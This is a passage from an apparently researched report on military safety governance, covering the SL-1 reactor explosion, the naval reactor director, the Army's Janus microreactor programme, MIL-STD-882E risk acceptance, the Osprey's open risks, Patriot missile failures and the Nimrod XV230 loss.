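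Removing fuel elements to inspect them knocked off more boron, so a formal review recommended stopping the inspections and continuing to run the reactor. Stopping the inspections made sense because they were causing damage. But the operators then kept running the reactor without their only direct way to see a fault that was still growing.

The control rods were sticking too. When operators dropped the five rods to shut down the reactor on December 23, two didn't move and a third fell half an inch and jammed. The central rod fell cleanly that day, although the board found at least one recent occasion when it hadn't. The crews recorded all this in the operating log. Combustion Engineering's project manager, who spent about half his time in Connecticut, testified that he did not know of any significant difficulty with the rods or of the log entries. The AEC's staff in Idaho knew little about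 how bad the problem was, and headquarters apparently knew nothing about it. Headquarters did know about the missing boron, but the reports it received did not describe the loss as serious.

Nobody in authority considered the boron loss and the sticking rods together, though each made the other worse. A core that has lost boron needs less rod movement to start up, which is more dangerous if a rod can stick and then jerk free.

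The AEC had also decided against putting more supervisors on site. Under an oral agreement, Combustion Engineering's supervisors did not have to attend night shifts when the work was routine. On November 29, 1960, the project manager asked the AEC to confirm this in writing, and the AEC had not replied when the reactor exploded. The company had suggested that the plant's growing programme of experiments might justify regular supervision on every shift, but the AEC's Idaho office and its Army Reactors Office believed that night supervisors would defeat part of the purpose, which was to learn how the plant ran with only military personnel.

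The Army reasonably wanted to know whether a military crew could manage alone, since an Arctic radar station would have no company engineers. But the servicemen were running a prototype with known faults, and their training covered routine shifts rather than reactor physics. The AEC could have run the same test with a supervisor in the next room, instructed to intervene only if something went wrong.

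No one brought in an outside reviewer after the reactor started up, either. Two AEC safety bodies had approved the plant in 1958 for power levels up to 3 megawatts, and staff of one of them wrote that any plan for higher power should come with a new report on the hazards. In late 1960 the Idaho office refused a proposal to run the reactor at 8.5 megawatts because of the radiation that routine operation would cause. It accepted a proposal for 4.7 megawatts, 57 per cent above the approved level, because it did not consider this a significant change, so it did not have to ask for a review.

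### How the board divided the blame

The board did not know the cause, so it qualified everything it wrote about blame. If its main hypothesis was right, it wrote, Combustion Engineering bore the immediate responsibility, because the company was on site and in charge of all reactor operations. The manager of the AEC's Idaho office shared the responsibility, since his office administered the contract and had to appraise the company's work. At headquarters, the Division of Reactor Development had to appraise the Idaho office, and the Division of Inspection had to check that such appraisals were made. The general manager, who had appointed the board, was responsible for the performance of the whole staff.

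The board absolved the military crew as a group. It said individual servicemen had some responsibility insofar as they worked within the company's organisation, but it had no evidence that their actions had caused the explosion. The Defense Department had no formal responsibility for the reactor because the AEC had never transferred the plant to it, although the department had asked for the plant and its personnel worked there around the clock.

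All these appraisals existed on paper, but the Idaho office's periodic safety visits did not cover nuclear safety. When headquarters examined the office in 1959, it accepted, without checking independently, assurances that the office was watching reactor safety. Combustion Engineering's safety committee reviewed the reactor in February 1959, when the company took over, and apparently did not review it again. The board concluded that within the AEC there had been "some lack of clear definition of assignments" for continuing safety appraisals, written standards and communication, and that clearer assignments might have prevented the accident.

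The job description of the AEC's Army Reactors Branch, approved by the general manager in 1959, included technical supervision of the construction and operation of reactors like SL-1. But the assistant director in charge of the branch told the board that he only planned, observed, advised and recommended, and could not give orders to the Idaho office. The branch thought Idaho was supervising SL-1, although an engineer who read the job description would have thought the branch was responsible.

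The board thought the servicemen and the company's supervisors might together have been "less effective than a single organization would have been", which is an argument for putting one body in charge. It also thought routine audits by people outside the operating organisation might have led to more caution, which is an argument for dividing authority. The two remedies are compatible if one body runs the reactor and another can inspect it. At SL-1, several bodies ran the reactor together, and nobody was inspecting its nuclear safety.

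Unclear assignments were not the only problem. The board noted that a mechanical stop on the central rod would have prevented the accident it imagined, whoever was in charge. Clear ownership had also failed to prevent an accident nine months earlier, which Tardiff also describes, at a test reactor in Pennsylvania that Westinghouse owned and ran under an AEC licence. On April 3, 1960, the reactor's power fell from about 38 to 17 megawatts for no apparent reason. The staff did not recognise this as abnormal and raised the control rods to restore power. A fuel element had failed and melted, and the extra power made the accident worse. Nobody was hurt, but radioactive material spread through the cooling system.

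According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Aftermath*, the AEC ordered that only fully qualified supervisors oversee maintenance and operation at its reactors. An AEC commissioner told Congress that no future design would let a single rod start the reaction, and that independent groups should appraise every reactor periodically. At low-power test reactors, two-page procedures grew into thick books, and some of the Idaho reactors took two years to start up again. The manager of the Idaho office resigned in December 1961, citing personal reasons, though some colleagues suspected that the AEC had wanted someone to take the blame for the accident.

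The rescue was handled better than the supervision had been. The Idaho office's emergency plan let rescuers receive up to 100 R to save a life and 25 R to save valuable property. Radiation inside the building was as high as 1,000 R an hour, or about 17 R a minute, so radiation-safety staff with stopwatches allowed each person one minute inside and then ordered him out. Twenty-two people received between 3 and 27 R. These doses were much higher than the AEC allowed its staff in normal work, but the plan tied each higher limit to a purpose that could justify it. The rescue also separated the job of enforcing safety limits from that of completing the mission, whereas battalion commanders at Desert Rock had been responsible for both.

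After the accident, the Army kept testing small reactors until 1965. The cost of the Vietnam War then led it to choose power plants that were cheaper to buy, although nuclear plants appeared to cost less over their lifetimes.

### One director for the Navy's reactors

In the Navy's reactor programme, by contrast, one officer held authority in both the agency that developed the reactors and the service that would use them. Captain Hyman Rickover, later an admiral, joined the AEC's reactor division in 1949 and also took charge of the Navy's own work on nuclear propulsion. President Ronald Reagan made this arrangement formal on February 1, 1982, with Executive Order 12344, whose text appears in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code. By then the Department of Energy had taken over the AEC's part of the work.

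Under the order, one director runs the naval reactor programme in both departments. The director may be a civilian or a naval officer, but must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. The job covers research, design, construction, testing, operating procedures, maintenance, refuelling and the "ultimate disposition" of the plant. The director also supervises the laboratories that design the reactors, runs the training, and has a say in selecting and assigning operators. In addition, the director sets and enforces the radiation standards that protect workers, crews and the public.

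Other provisions protect the director from pressure. The term is eight years, longer than most cabinet secretaries stay in office. The President must approve the appointment, and the Navy and Energy secretaries can end it early only if they both agree. A Navy secretary who wanted to send a submarine to sea before the director thought its reactor was ready could not replace the director without the Energy secretary's agreement. The director can also go straight to either secretary. Congress provided in 1984 that the order would remain in force until changed by law, and it restated this in December 2025 in the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025). A later president therefore can't undo the arrangement with a new order.

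The director has wide authority, but only over the reactor and its radiation. The order does not put the director in charge of where a submarine sails or what it attacks. A submarine captain chooses the tactics but must stay within the reactor's limits, much as the Air Force's cloud-sampling pilots in Nevada had to stay within the AEC's dose limit.

The naval programme has a far better reputation for safety than the Army's programme had, and the comparison with SL-1 offers some support for crediting its single director. If the structure made the Navy's reactors safer, the most likely reason is the director's authority over operations. The director directly supervises the prototype reactors and can enforce standards. The director's two posts are a weaker explanation, because the Army had a similar arrangement. The Army Reactors Branch belonged to the AEC and reported separately to the Army's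 Chief of Engineers, but its head could not give orders to the people running SL-1.

The order can't explain the programme's early record, because Reagan issued it more than thirty years after Rickover took charge. Reagan said it was meant to preserve the structure and practices the programme had already developed. Rickover's technical standards and the selection of crews may have mattered as much as how the programme was organised, and a good record also makes it easier to persuade a president and Congress to leave a programme alone. The two services also wanted different things. The Army wanted a plant so simple that a small crew could run it in the Arctic, and gave up its programme when money was short. The Navy put its reactors inside ships, where crews lived next to them and an accident could mean losing the ship.

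With only one naval programme to study, nobody can separate these influences cleanly. The structure probably helped, because it removed the gaps that the SL-1 board found. At SL-1, the log entries about sticking rods never reached anyone with both the knowledge and the power to stop the reactor. The naval order makes one person responsible for dealing with such problems, and that person cannot argue that another office had the job.

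One weakness of this arrangement is that the director writes the safety rules, enforces them, and is responsible for the programme that has to obey them. No civilian regulator has to approve the director's decisions, even if the director misjudges a hazard. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American civilian reactors but not the Navy's. A single chain of authority prevents confusion about who should act, but it relies heavily on the judgement of the person at the top. The requirement for technical experience and the long term in office reduce the risk of misjudgement but do not remove it.

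### Weapons that one body designs and another holds

A 1953 agreement divided the work of developing and producing nuclear weapons between the AEC and the Pentagon, and no single director was in charge of them. When the armed forces took custody of the stockpile, the President kept the authority to use the weapons.

The transfer of custody had a greater effect on the safety of weapons in peacetime. An armed force that holds a bomb decides where to store it, how to move it, and whether to load it onto an aircraft full of fuel. The laboratory that designed the bomb knows best what a fire or a crash might do to it. Once the armed forces had custody, a laboratory that found a fault in a weapon needed their cooperation to repair it, and commanders had fewer weapons available during repairs.

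Both sides in such a disagreement have reasonable concerns. The laboratory is concerned about a catastrophic accident and the commander about a war, though neither will probably ever happen. The naval director avoids part of this problem by keeping technical authority over a reactor after the Navy has taken it to sea. Weapon designers no longer possess a weapon once they deliver it, so they lose the simplest way to insist on a repair.

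### Commercial reactors on Army bases

The Army is now returning to small reactors, this time with private owners. In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14299, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), which told the Defense Department, acting through the Army, to start running a reactor "regulated by the United States Army" at a domestic base by September 30, 2028. On August 26, 2026, the Army chose five companies for the resulting programme, Janus, and paired each with a base, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches agreement with private industry for nuclear micro-reactors* (2026). The companies are Antares, BWXT, General Atomics, Radiant and Westinghouse. They will share up to $2.2 billion in government money, and the Army expects private investment to help bring the total to more than 20 microreactors.

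The Army's reason is that an enemy might attack the civilian electricity grid or cut off fuel supplies. This resembles the case for SL-1, except that the vulnerable supply line now runs to large bases in places like Georgia and North Carolina. The division of responsibility is quite different:

| | SL-1 in 1960 | Navy reactors | Janus reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who operates the reactor | Combustion Engineering, with a military crew | The Navy | The company that owns it |
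| Who sets and enforces the safety rules | The AEC, with duties spread over several offices | The programme's director | The Army |
| Who may call for outside review | The AEC's Idaho office, which did not ask for one after start-up | The director | The Army, which can ask the Energy Department for advice |
| Who deals with the reactor at the end | The AEC | The director | The company removes it; the Energy Department is expected to take the waste |

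The companies will own the reactors and employ the people who run them. This avoids the awkward arrangement at SL-1, where servicemen ran the plant and a company supervised them for part of the day. The Army will supply technical knowledge and other support, according to Federal News Network's *Army awards $2.2B in contracts for nuclear microreactors* (2026). The contracts cover construction and the first year of operation, and the Army pays the companies as they reach milestones. The law firm Orrick's *Beyond the NRC* (2026) says the companies bear any cost overruns under this kind of agreement. This gives them a reason to control costs, but they also lose money whenever a safety problem delays a milestone.

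#### Who licenses them

The Army will license the reactors itself. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the President may authorise the Defense Department to acquire and operate reactors for military purposes without an NRC licence. The law firm Pillsbury concludes that this authority extends to reactors run by the Army's contractors, as long as the facility is "for military purposes". Orrick, another law firm, thinks a reactor could still qualify if it sold a little electricity off the base. If selling power became its main purpose, the NRC would have to license it.

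The Army is also open about its commercial aims. Jeff Waksman, who leads its energy work, said Janus will have succeeded only when several companies have reliable, affordable reactors to sell outside the military. These aims do not by themselves rule out the legal exemption from civilian regulation, because a reactor that keeps a base running during a blackout has an obvious military purpose. But the exemption becomes harder to justify the more a project depends on selling power to customers such as a neighbouring data centre.

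The Army Reactor Office, which will be the regulator, has had little recent practice with power reactors. *Army Reactor Program Regulatory Bases Supporting Army Regulation 50–7* (McDowell, Cabe and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Army wrote the 2016 version of its rules mainly for one research reactor and for dismantling old plants. The 2025 draft revision extends the rules to power reactors on bases and in deployed areas. It requires permits, inspections and regular reports, and the Army must certify an operator's training, maintenance, record-keeping and methods for correcting faults. Several of these failed at SL-1. For the draft, the Army drew on the practices of the NRC, the Department of Energy, the naval reactor programme and foreign regulators.

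A single named regulator with written duties is a clear improvement on the arrangement in Idaho, but the Army is also the customer, the landlord and the service that has to meet the President's deadline of September 2028. An inspector who finds a fault that summer will have to report it to an organisation under pressure to get the reactor running. The naval director faces similar pressure, but has an eight-year term, reports to a second department and holds a post protected by statute. The order for the Army's reactors contains weaker safeguards against this pressure, since the Energy Secretary gives the Defense Secretary technical advice only "as requested", in the words of the White House.

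The Army and its suppliers also have reasons to make the reactors safe. The people most exposed to an accident would be the Army's own soldiers and their families, which gives commanders a direct reason to care. Companies that hope to sell the same design to civilian customers will need an NRC licence later, and a design that cut corners for the Army would be a poor basis for an application. Breaking Defense's *5 key questions the Army is still working out for its nuclear* (2026) reports that the Army is talking to the NRC so that companies don't receive contradictory instructions on matters such as which materials qualify. But Waksman also said that no formal NRC process exists for the Army's reactors, and that an Army licence will not automatically lead to an NRC one. Although the NRC can help make the rules consistent, it has no power to stop a reactor on an Army base from starting up.

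#### Who pays if something goes wrong

Operators of civilian reactors fall under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal scheme for compensating people after a nuclear accident. Under a related arrangement, the government indemnifies the Department of Energy's contractors, meaning it promises to cover claims against them. Orrick explains that Janus falls outside both, so its companies do not automatically get either protection.

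The Army could indemnify them under Public Law 85-804, which lets the government cover contractors for unusually hazardous work. It could also run the project under the Energy Department's authority, which would extend that department's indemnity to the Army's contractors. The Pentagon used the second method for an earlier microreactor, Project Pele. The Energy Communities Alliance's *National Defense Authorization Act Moves Forward in Congress* reported that a defence bill included new authority to indemnify nuclear projects on Pentagon land. In March 2026, however, Orrick still described only the two older methods and expected indemnity to be a central issue in the negotiations.

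The choice affects accident victims and reactor safety as well as the companies' finances. A small reactor company could not pay for a serious accident out of its own funds, so without an indemnity the people harmed might win a lawsuit and collect very little. A full indemnity would give them a better chance of being paid, but the company would have less financial reason to prevent an accident. It would also involve the Energy Department more in the project, giving the department more reason to examine the safety of reactors whose accidents it might have to pay for.

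Waste raises a similar problem on a longer timescale. According to Breaking Defense, the contracts require companies to remove all radioactive material from a site within two years after operation ends. After SL-1, by contrast, clean-up crews buried the contaminated remains of the building about 1,600 feet from where it had stood. The Army intends to pay the Energy Department to take ownership of the Janus waste, but Waksman said in August 2026 that the two had not yet finalized an agreement. He also acknowledged "a very real chance" that at least one of the companies would fail. A bankrupt company may be unable to remove its reactor as its contract requires, which would leave the reactor on the Army's land.

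## Formal risk acceptance in weapons software and converted civil aircraft

The Army plans to license its new microreactors itself, but most American military equipment goes through a different procedure. Engineers list the hazards and reduce them as far as money and time allow, and a named official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The procedure comes from the Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, which covers hardware and software from design to disposal.

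The current text is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), an amended version that mainly added wording about harm to civilians. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reviewed the amendments and listed no changes to the risk tables. A full successor, 882F, was still a possibility in 2024.

### From a hazard to a signature

A hazard, in the standard's terms, is a condition that could lead to a mishap, meaning unintended death, injury, illness, damage or environmental harm. Engineers first judge how bad the mishap could be and put it in one of four severity categories:

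- **Catastrophic (1):** death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million.
- **Critical (2):** permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
- **Marginal (3):** an injury or illness that costs at least one working day, moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
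- **Negligible (4):** anything less.

The top severity category is so broad that it covers both a fault that could kill one mechanic and one that could kill everyone aboard a transport aircraft.

The engineers then choose a probability level, from A to F. The standard prefers measured failure rates, but allows verbal descriptions where nobody has the data. Severity and probability together give the risk level:

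| Probability over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Frequent: likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B. Probable: will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C. Occasional: likely to occur sometime | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D. Remote: unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
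| E. Improbable: so unlikely that it may never occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F. Eliminated: incapable of occurring | None | None | None | None |

The level of a risk determines who may accept it. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering, a high risk needs approval from the acquisition executive of either the armed service or the Pentagon, the most senior official for buying equipment in each. A program executive officer, who oversees a group of related projects, can accept a serious risk. The program manager, who runs the individual project, can accept medium and low risks. The official must accept the risk before the system exposes anyone to the known hazard.

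All these officials work on the buying side. The program manager also has to account for the project's cost, schedule and performance, so the person who accepts a medium risk is often the one a delay would hurt most. The standard balances this with a user representative, a command that speaks for the people who will operate the equipment. The representative takes part throughout the system's life and must formally concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. It must also be equal in rank to the official who accepts the risk.

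For a test, the user representative is the command responsible for the people exposed. For equipment entering regular service, the 2012 text relies on JCIDS, a Pentagon process for setting military requirements, to designate the representative. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, a new process replaced JCIDS on January 15, 2026, so that part of the definition needs updating.

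#### One hazard, three risk levels

Suppose a gear in a transport aircraft can crack in flight and cause a crash. People would probably die, so the severity is Catastrophic. The engineers expect several such crashes over the life of the fleet, so the probability is Occasional. Together, these ratings make the risk 1C, which counts as high, and the aircraft can't carry anyone unless the service's acquisition executive accepts the risk and the users concur.

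The engineers then fit a sensor that detects metal flakes in the gearbox oil and warns the crew to land. A crash is now unlikely for any one aircraft, but one can still reasonably be expected somewhere in the fleet. The risk falls to 1D, which is Serious, and a program executive officer can accept it if the users concur.

Next, the manufacturer switches to a cleaner steel. If this brings the probability below about one in a million, the usual threshold for Improbable, the risk becomes 1E, or Medium. The program manager can then accept it without the users' formal concurrence, even though a gear failure would still kill the crew. The risk can't go lower unless a redesign eliminates the hazard.

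The step from D to E therefore matters greatly, and where data are scarce it depends on whether someone judges a failure "unlikely" or "so unlikely" that it may never happen. A manager whose project is late has a reason to prefer the second description. The standard limits this temptation by requiring the project to record any numerical definitions of probability it uses, and every risk assessment and acceptance, in a hazard log that both the contractor and the government can read.

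The contractor does much of the analysis but accepts none of the risk on the government's behalf. This division also matters in injury lawsuits, because American law can shield a supplier from liability for a design that the government approved.

#### Instructions as a last resort

The standard ranks ways of reducing risk from the most to the least effective. The best is to choose a design without the hazard. If that isn't feasible, engineers should alter the design to make a mishap less likely or less severe, then add safety devices, then add warnings. Written procedures, training, signs and protective equipment come last. For catastrophic and critical hazards, a project should avoid relying on these last measures alone.

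Software needs a separate method because engineers cannot estimate its chance of failure from historical data, as they can for a gear. Instead, they assess how much control the software has. This ranges from software that controls dangerous hardware with no time for anyone to intervene, to software that has no effect on safety. The more control it has and the worse the possible mishap, the more checking it needs. For the most dangerous combinations, the project must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. If it skips any of that work, it must record a high risk, and the program manager must either pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

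This sensibly treats ignorance about software as a risk in itself. A project team can't call its software safe just because nobody has seen it fail yet.

Individual organisations can also adapt the tables with approval. The Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement for one of its test centres, treats a risk the standard calls "serious" as "high".

The standard is a clear improvement on Desert Rock V, where no commander had to sign for an exposure within the Army's limit. Someone must now sign before the exposure begins, and a command that represents the users must agree if the risk is serious, though neither signature makes the equipment safer.

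### Old risks on the Osprey

The V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, has operated for years with formally recorded but unresolved risks. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, reported that 28 serious and medium risks specific to the aircraft were unresolved. Their median age was about nine years, and 17 had been open for between six and 14 years.

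In November 2023, a gearbox failed on an Air Force Osprey and the aircraft crashed near the Japanese island of Yakushima, killing eight people. Engineering reports suggested that a gear had probably cracked because of an inclusion, a flaw in the metal. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, unpublished risk assessments showed that NAVAIR, the Navy's aircraft command, had known about the danger from inclusions for more than a decade.

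Some of the risks are listed as open only for record-keeping. A Navy review in December 2025 listed 12 further serious assessments, 11 at level 1D and one at 2C. The Air Current explained that some were "controlled", such as a rapid loss of engine power when landing in poor visibility, while others were "accepted" after the programme took steps to reduce them. Some entries, such as the danger of hitting wires, apply to military flying in general and stay open so that officials can watch for trends. GAO left six such general risks out of its count of 28.

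The delays also have a reasonable explanation. Officials told GAO that the fixes were expensive, took years to engineer, and had to suit several services with fleets of different sizes. NAVAIR maintains that the Osprey is airworthy under its existing controls and says the services are carrying out the review's 32 recommendations. Grounding the Osprey until every aircraft had new gearboxes would have left the services without it for a long time.

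But the services had weakened those controls. GAO found that they did not regularly share information on hazards, accidents, emergency procedures or maintenance (Defense One, 2025). If a safety measure consists partly of telling crews what to do when a warning light comes on, the services have to share what they learn about that light.

The core of the standard requires a new acceptance when new evidence changes the estimated risk, but it sets no deadline for fixing the problem. An official can accept a risk as a temporary measure and then change jobs while crews keep flying with it. In a joint programme, the lead service also holds the authority to accept risks, so an airman may depend on a decision by another service's official. The hazard log at least let the auditors count the unresolved risks and work out how old they were.

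### Dhahran and the missing number

The Army designed the Patriot air-defence system to protect forces in Europe from Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles. To avoid detection, a Patriot battery would run for a few hours in one place and then move. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used Patriots against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which flew more than twice as fast as the original targets. The Army also generally kept the batteries in permanent positions.

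On February 25, 1991, a Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 97 people. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported that no Patriots were fired at the Scud. Alpha Battery, which was protecting the Dhahran air base, had been running for more than 100 hours.

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the system's computer handled time. When the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it should appear next. The system then searched only the range gate, a small area around that point.

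The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer had to convert the count into a number with a fractional part. One-tenth has no exact form in binary arithmetic, just as one-third has none in decimals, and the computer had only 24 binary digits in which to store the result. The tiny error from each tenth of a second added up for as long as the system stayed on:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
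|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

A third of a second seems harmless, but the target was moving very fast. The figures in the table imply a speed of about 2,000 metres a second:

0.3433 seconds × 2,000 metres per second ≈ 687 metres

Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles an hour, or roughly 1,680 metres a second. At that speed the shift would be about 575 metres. This makes no practical difference, because the Patriot stopped tracking a Scud once the range gate had shifted by half, which by GAO's figures happened at about 137 metres.

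#### Two weeks of warning

The Army had found the problem before the attack. On February 11 the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, which maintained the software, received data from Israel showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The error grew in proportion to time, so a shift of 50 per cent would take about 20 hours. Army officials did not do this calculation. They thought the Israeli case was unusual and assumed that other units did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time.

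The office corrected the software and released the new version on February 16. On February 21 it sent Patriot users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and saying that a software change was on its way. The message did not define a very long run time because officials assumed that nobody would keep a battery running long enough for it to lose its targets.

The new software arrived in Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

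A safety limit would have required very little downtime. Restarting the system reset the clock to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. If the message had included an instruction to restart every eight hours, Alpha Battery would have been out of operation for a few minutes a day, and the remaining error would have been small enough for the system to track a Scud. The battery would then have had a chance to fire, though a hit would not have been guaranteed.

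The officials in Huntsville changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict. Moving each version around a war zone took time, and installing it meant shutting a battery down for at least an hour or two. The officials had little information on how the systems were performing, partly because American commanders had declined to attach portable data recorders, fearing that these might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders used the recorders, which is how the fault was discovered.

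The project office could have calculated the 20-hour limit but did not know that batteries were running for days. The crews at Dhahran knew how long theirs had been running but had no way to tell that it mattered. Both groups belonged to the same army, so a formal division between a civilian developer and a military user can't explain the failure.

The Patriot case also shows why the present standard ranks written instructions last. Until the new software arrived, the soldiers' safety depended on a sentence in a message, and the sentence was too vague to follow. Nobody had worked out the risk of running a Patriot for 100 hours, so no official had formally accepted it.

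### The automatic mode in 2003

Twelve years later, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries did fire, but at the wrong targets. They shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the system since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he reports that a contractor's engineer told him the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. It made sense to automate Safeguard heavily because hardly anything friendly would be in the way at that height, but Patriot had to work much lower, among ordinary aircraft.

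When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. During the Gulf War, crews used it against Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a person to direct every step of an interception. Hawley thinks the Army came out of the war overconfident in the automatic mode, and in 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the dangers of relying on automation in air defence. Over the following years, the Army staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and gave them less training.

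A safety measure that exists only as an instruction can disappear in this way without any engineer changing the machine. The original rule against automatic operation was a sound response to a known weakness in the software, but it left the switch for automatic operation in place.

#### How the two aircraft were lost

The Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. Patriot crews had no general air-defence role in the invasion, but the rules let them defend themselves against such missiles, and the battery fired.

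Commanders then left the batteries in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby as a precaution, so that nothing could fire until somebody had taken a second look. Radar interference later produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order had the same effect as an order to fire. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile, and its seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

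An Army board recommended a reprimand for that officer, finding that the officer should have ordered an abort after the launch, given the available evidence. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do. The officer had either forgotten what the automatic mode would do or had never known. The precaution also made the danger harder to see because it gave the ordinary word "ready" a second, lethal meaning.

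#### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, considered Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. But the board found three weaknesses behind the friendly-fire incidents.

The electronic system for telling friend from enemy performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The board was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a proper fix. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) describes a briefing in which the Army had also acknowledged that identification was already known to be unreliable. Air-defence units also shared information badly, so a battery could be largely on its own.

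The third weakness was how the Army operated Patriot. The procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board thought this would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine missile engagements amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. The Army's briefing had similarly recommended manual operation in 2003.

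A system can seem reliable and still be dangerous when nearly everything in the sky is friendly, because even rare errors then make up a large share of its shots. Patriot's two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 flights amount to about one in 20,000. But Patriot made only 11 engagements in all, so the two mistakes were 18 per cent of them, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

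The Army's original reason for automation remains valid. Against a large salvo of missiles, a crew that insists on approving each shot may be killed while it is still deciding. After the loss of the Tornado and then the F/A-18, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, but the Army could not have known that in advance.

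Hawley argues that people are very bad at watching a machine for hours and then intervening correctly within seconds, and that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The legal requirement of "positive human control" over such systems has never had a clear definition. Hawley compares it with the Pentagon's later policy on autonomous weapons. After 2003 the Army added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's output, but by 2017 it had not substantially lengthened their training.

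Under the current safety standard, the choice of mode would affect how thoroughly Patriot's software had to be checked. In semi-automatic mode, the software needs a person to complete the command to fire. With enough independent safeguards, that would put it in the third of the standard's five categories of control. In automatic mode it would fall into the second category, or the first if the crew had no time to intervene. For a mishap that could kill, moving to either category would raise the required checking to the maximum, including analysis of the code. A crew can change modes by flipping a switch, without consulting the engineers who did the checking.

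### Civil products in military service

The Patriot was designed as a weapon, but armed forces also buy civil products and adapt them. This is usually cheaper than developing something new, and it lets them draw on years of experience with the original. Adapting civil products is the closest earlier parallel to the military use of a general-purpose AI model, which a company develops for everyone and an armed force then puts to its own uses.

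A good civilian safety record is useful evidence only about a product's civilian use. An airliner that has carried passengers safely for years may behave differently with extra fuel pipes, weapons or electronics, or when it circles low over the sea for ten hours. The Pentagon's standard includes commercial products in its definition of a system's software, and it requires engineers to identify hazards from the intended use and operating environment. A civil product therefore needs a new analysis when it enters military service, even if it is unaltered.

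#### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft that the Royal Air Force flew from 1969, was developed from the Comet, the world's first jet airliner. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan a few minutes after refuelling in flight. All 14 servicemen aboard died.

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that fuel had most probably escaped during the refuelling and reached a very hot air pipe in a bay near the wing root. Three changes to the aircraft over 20 years had created the danger. The original Nimrod of 1969 had a pipe that carried hot air between the engines, so that crews could shut some down on patrol and restart them later. About ten years later, engineers added a cooling system that used the same hot air, which kept part of the pipe hot for much of a flight.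 In-flight refuelling, which the RAF fitted in a hurry for the Falklands War of 1982 and made permanent in 1989, created a new way for fuel to escape near the pipe.

Each change met a military need that the Comet's designers had never had to consider, and each looked manageable on its own. Together the changes created a hazard, and by then the Comet's record as an airliner was barely relevant to it.

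#### The safety case and the three parties

The Ministry of Defence had a good opportunity to find the problem before the accident. Between 2001 and 2005 it commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod, a document that sets out an aircraft's hazards and the argument and evidence that it is acceptably safe for its intended use. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the analysis. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser, and the ministry's Nimrod project team managed the work and accepted the result.

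Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He thought that careful work would have revealed the danger, but that everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for over 30 years. The safety case therefore became paperwork to confirm that assumption.

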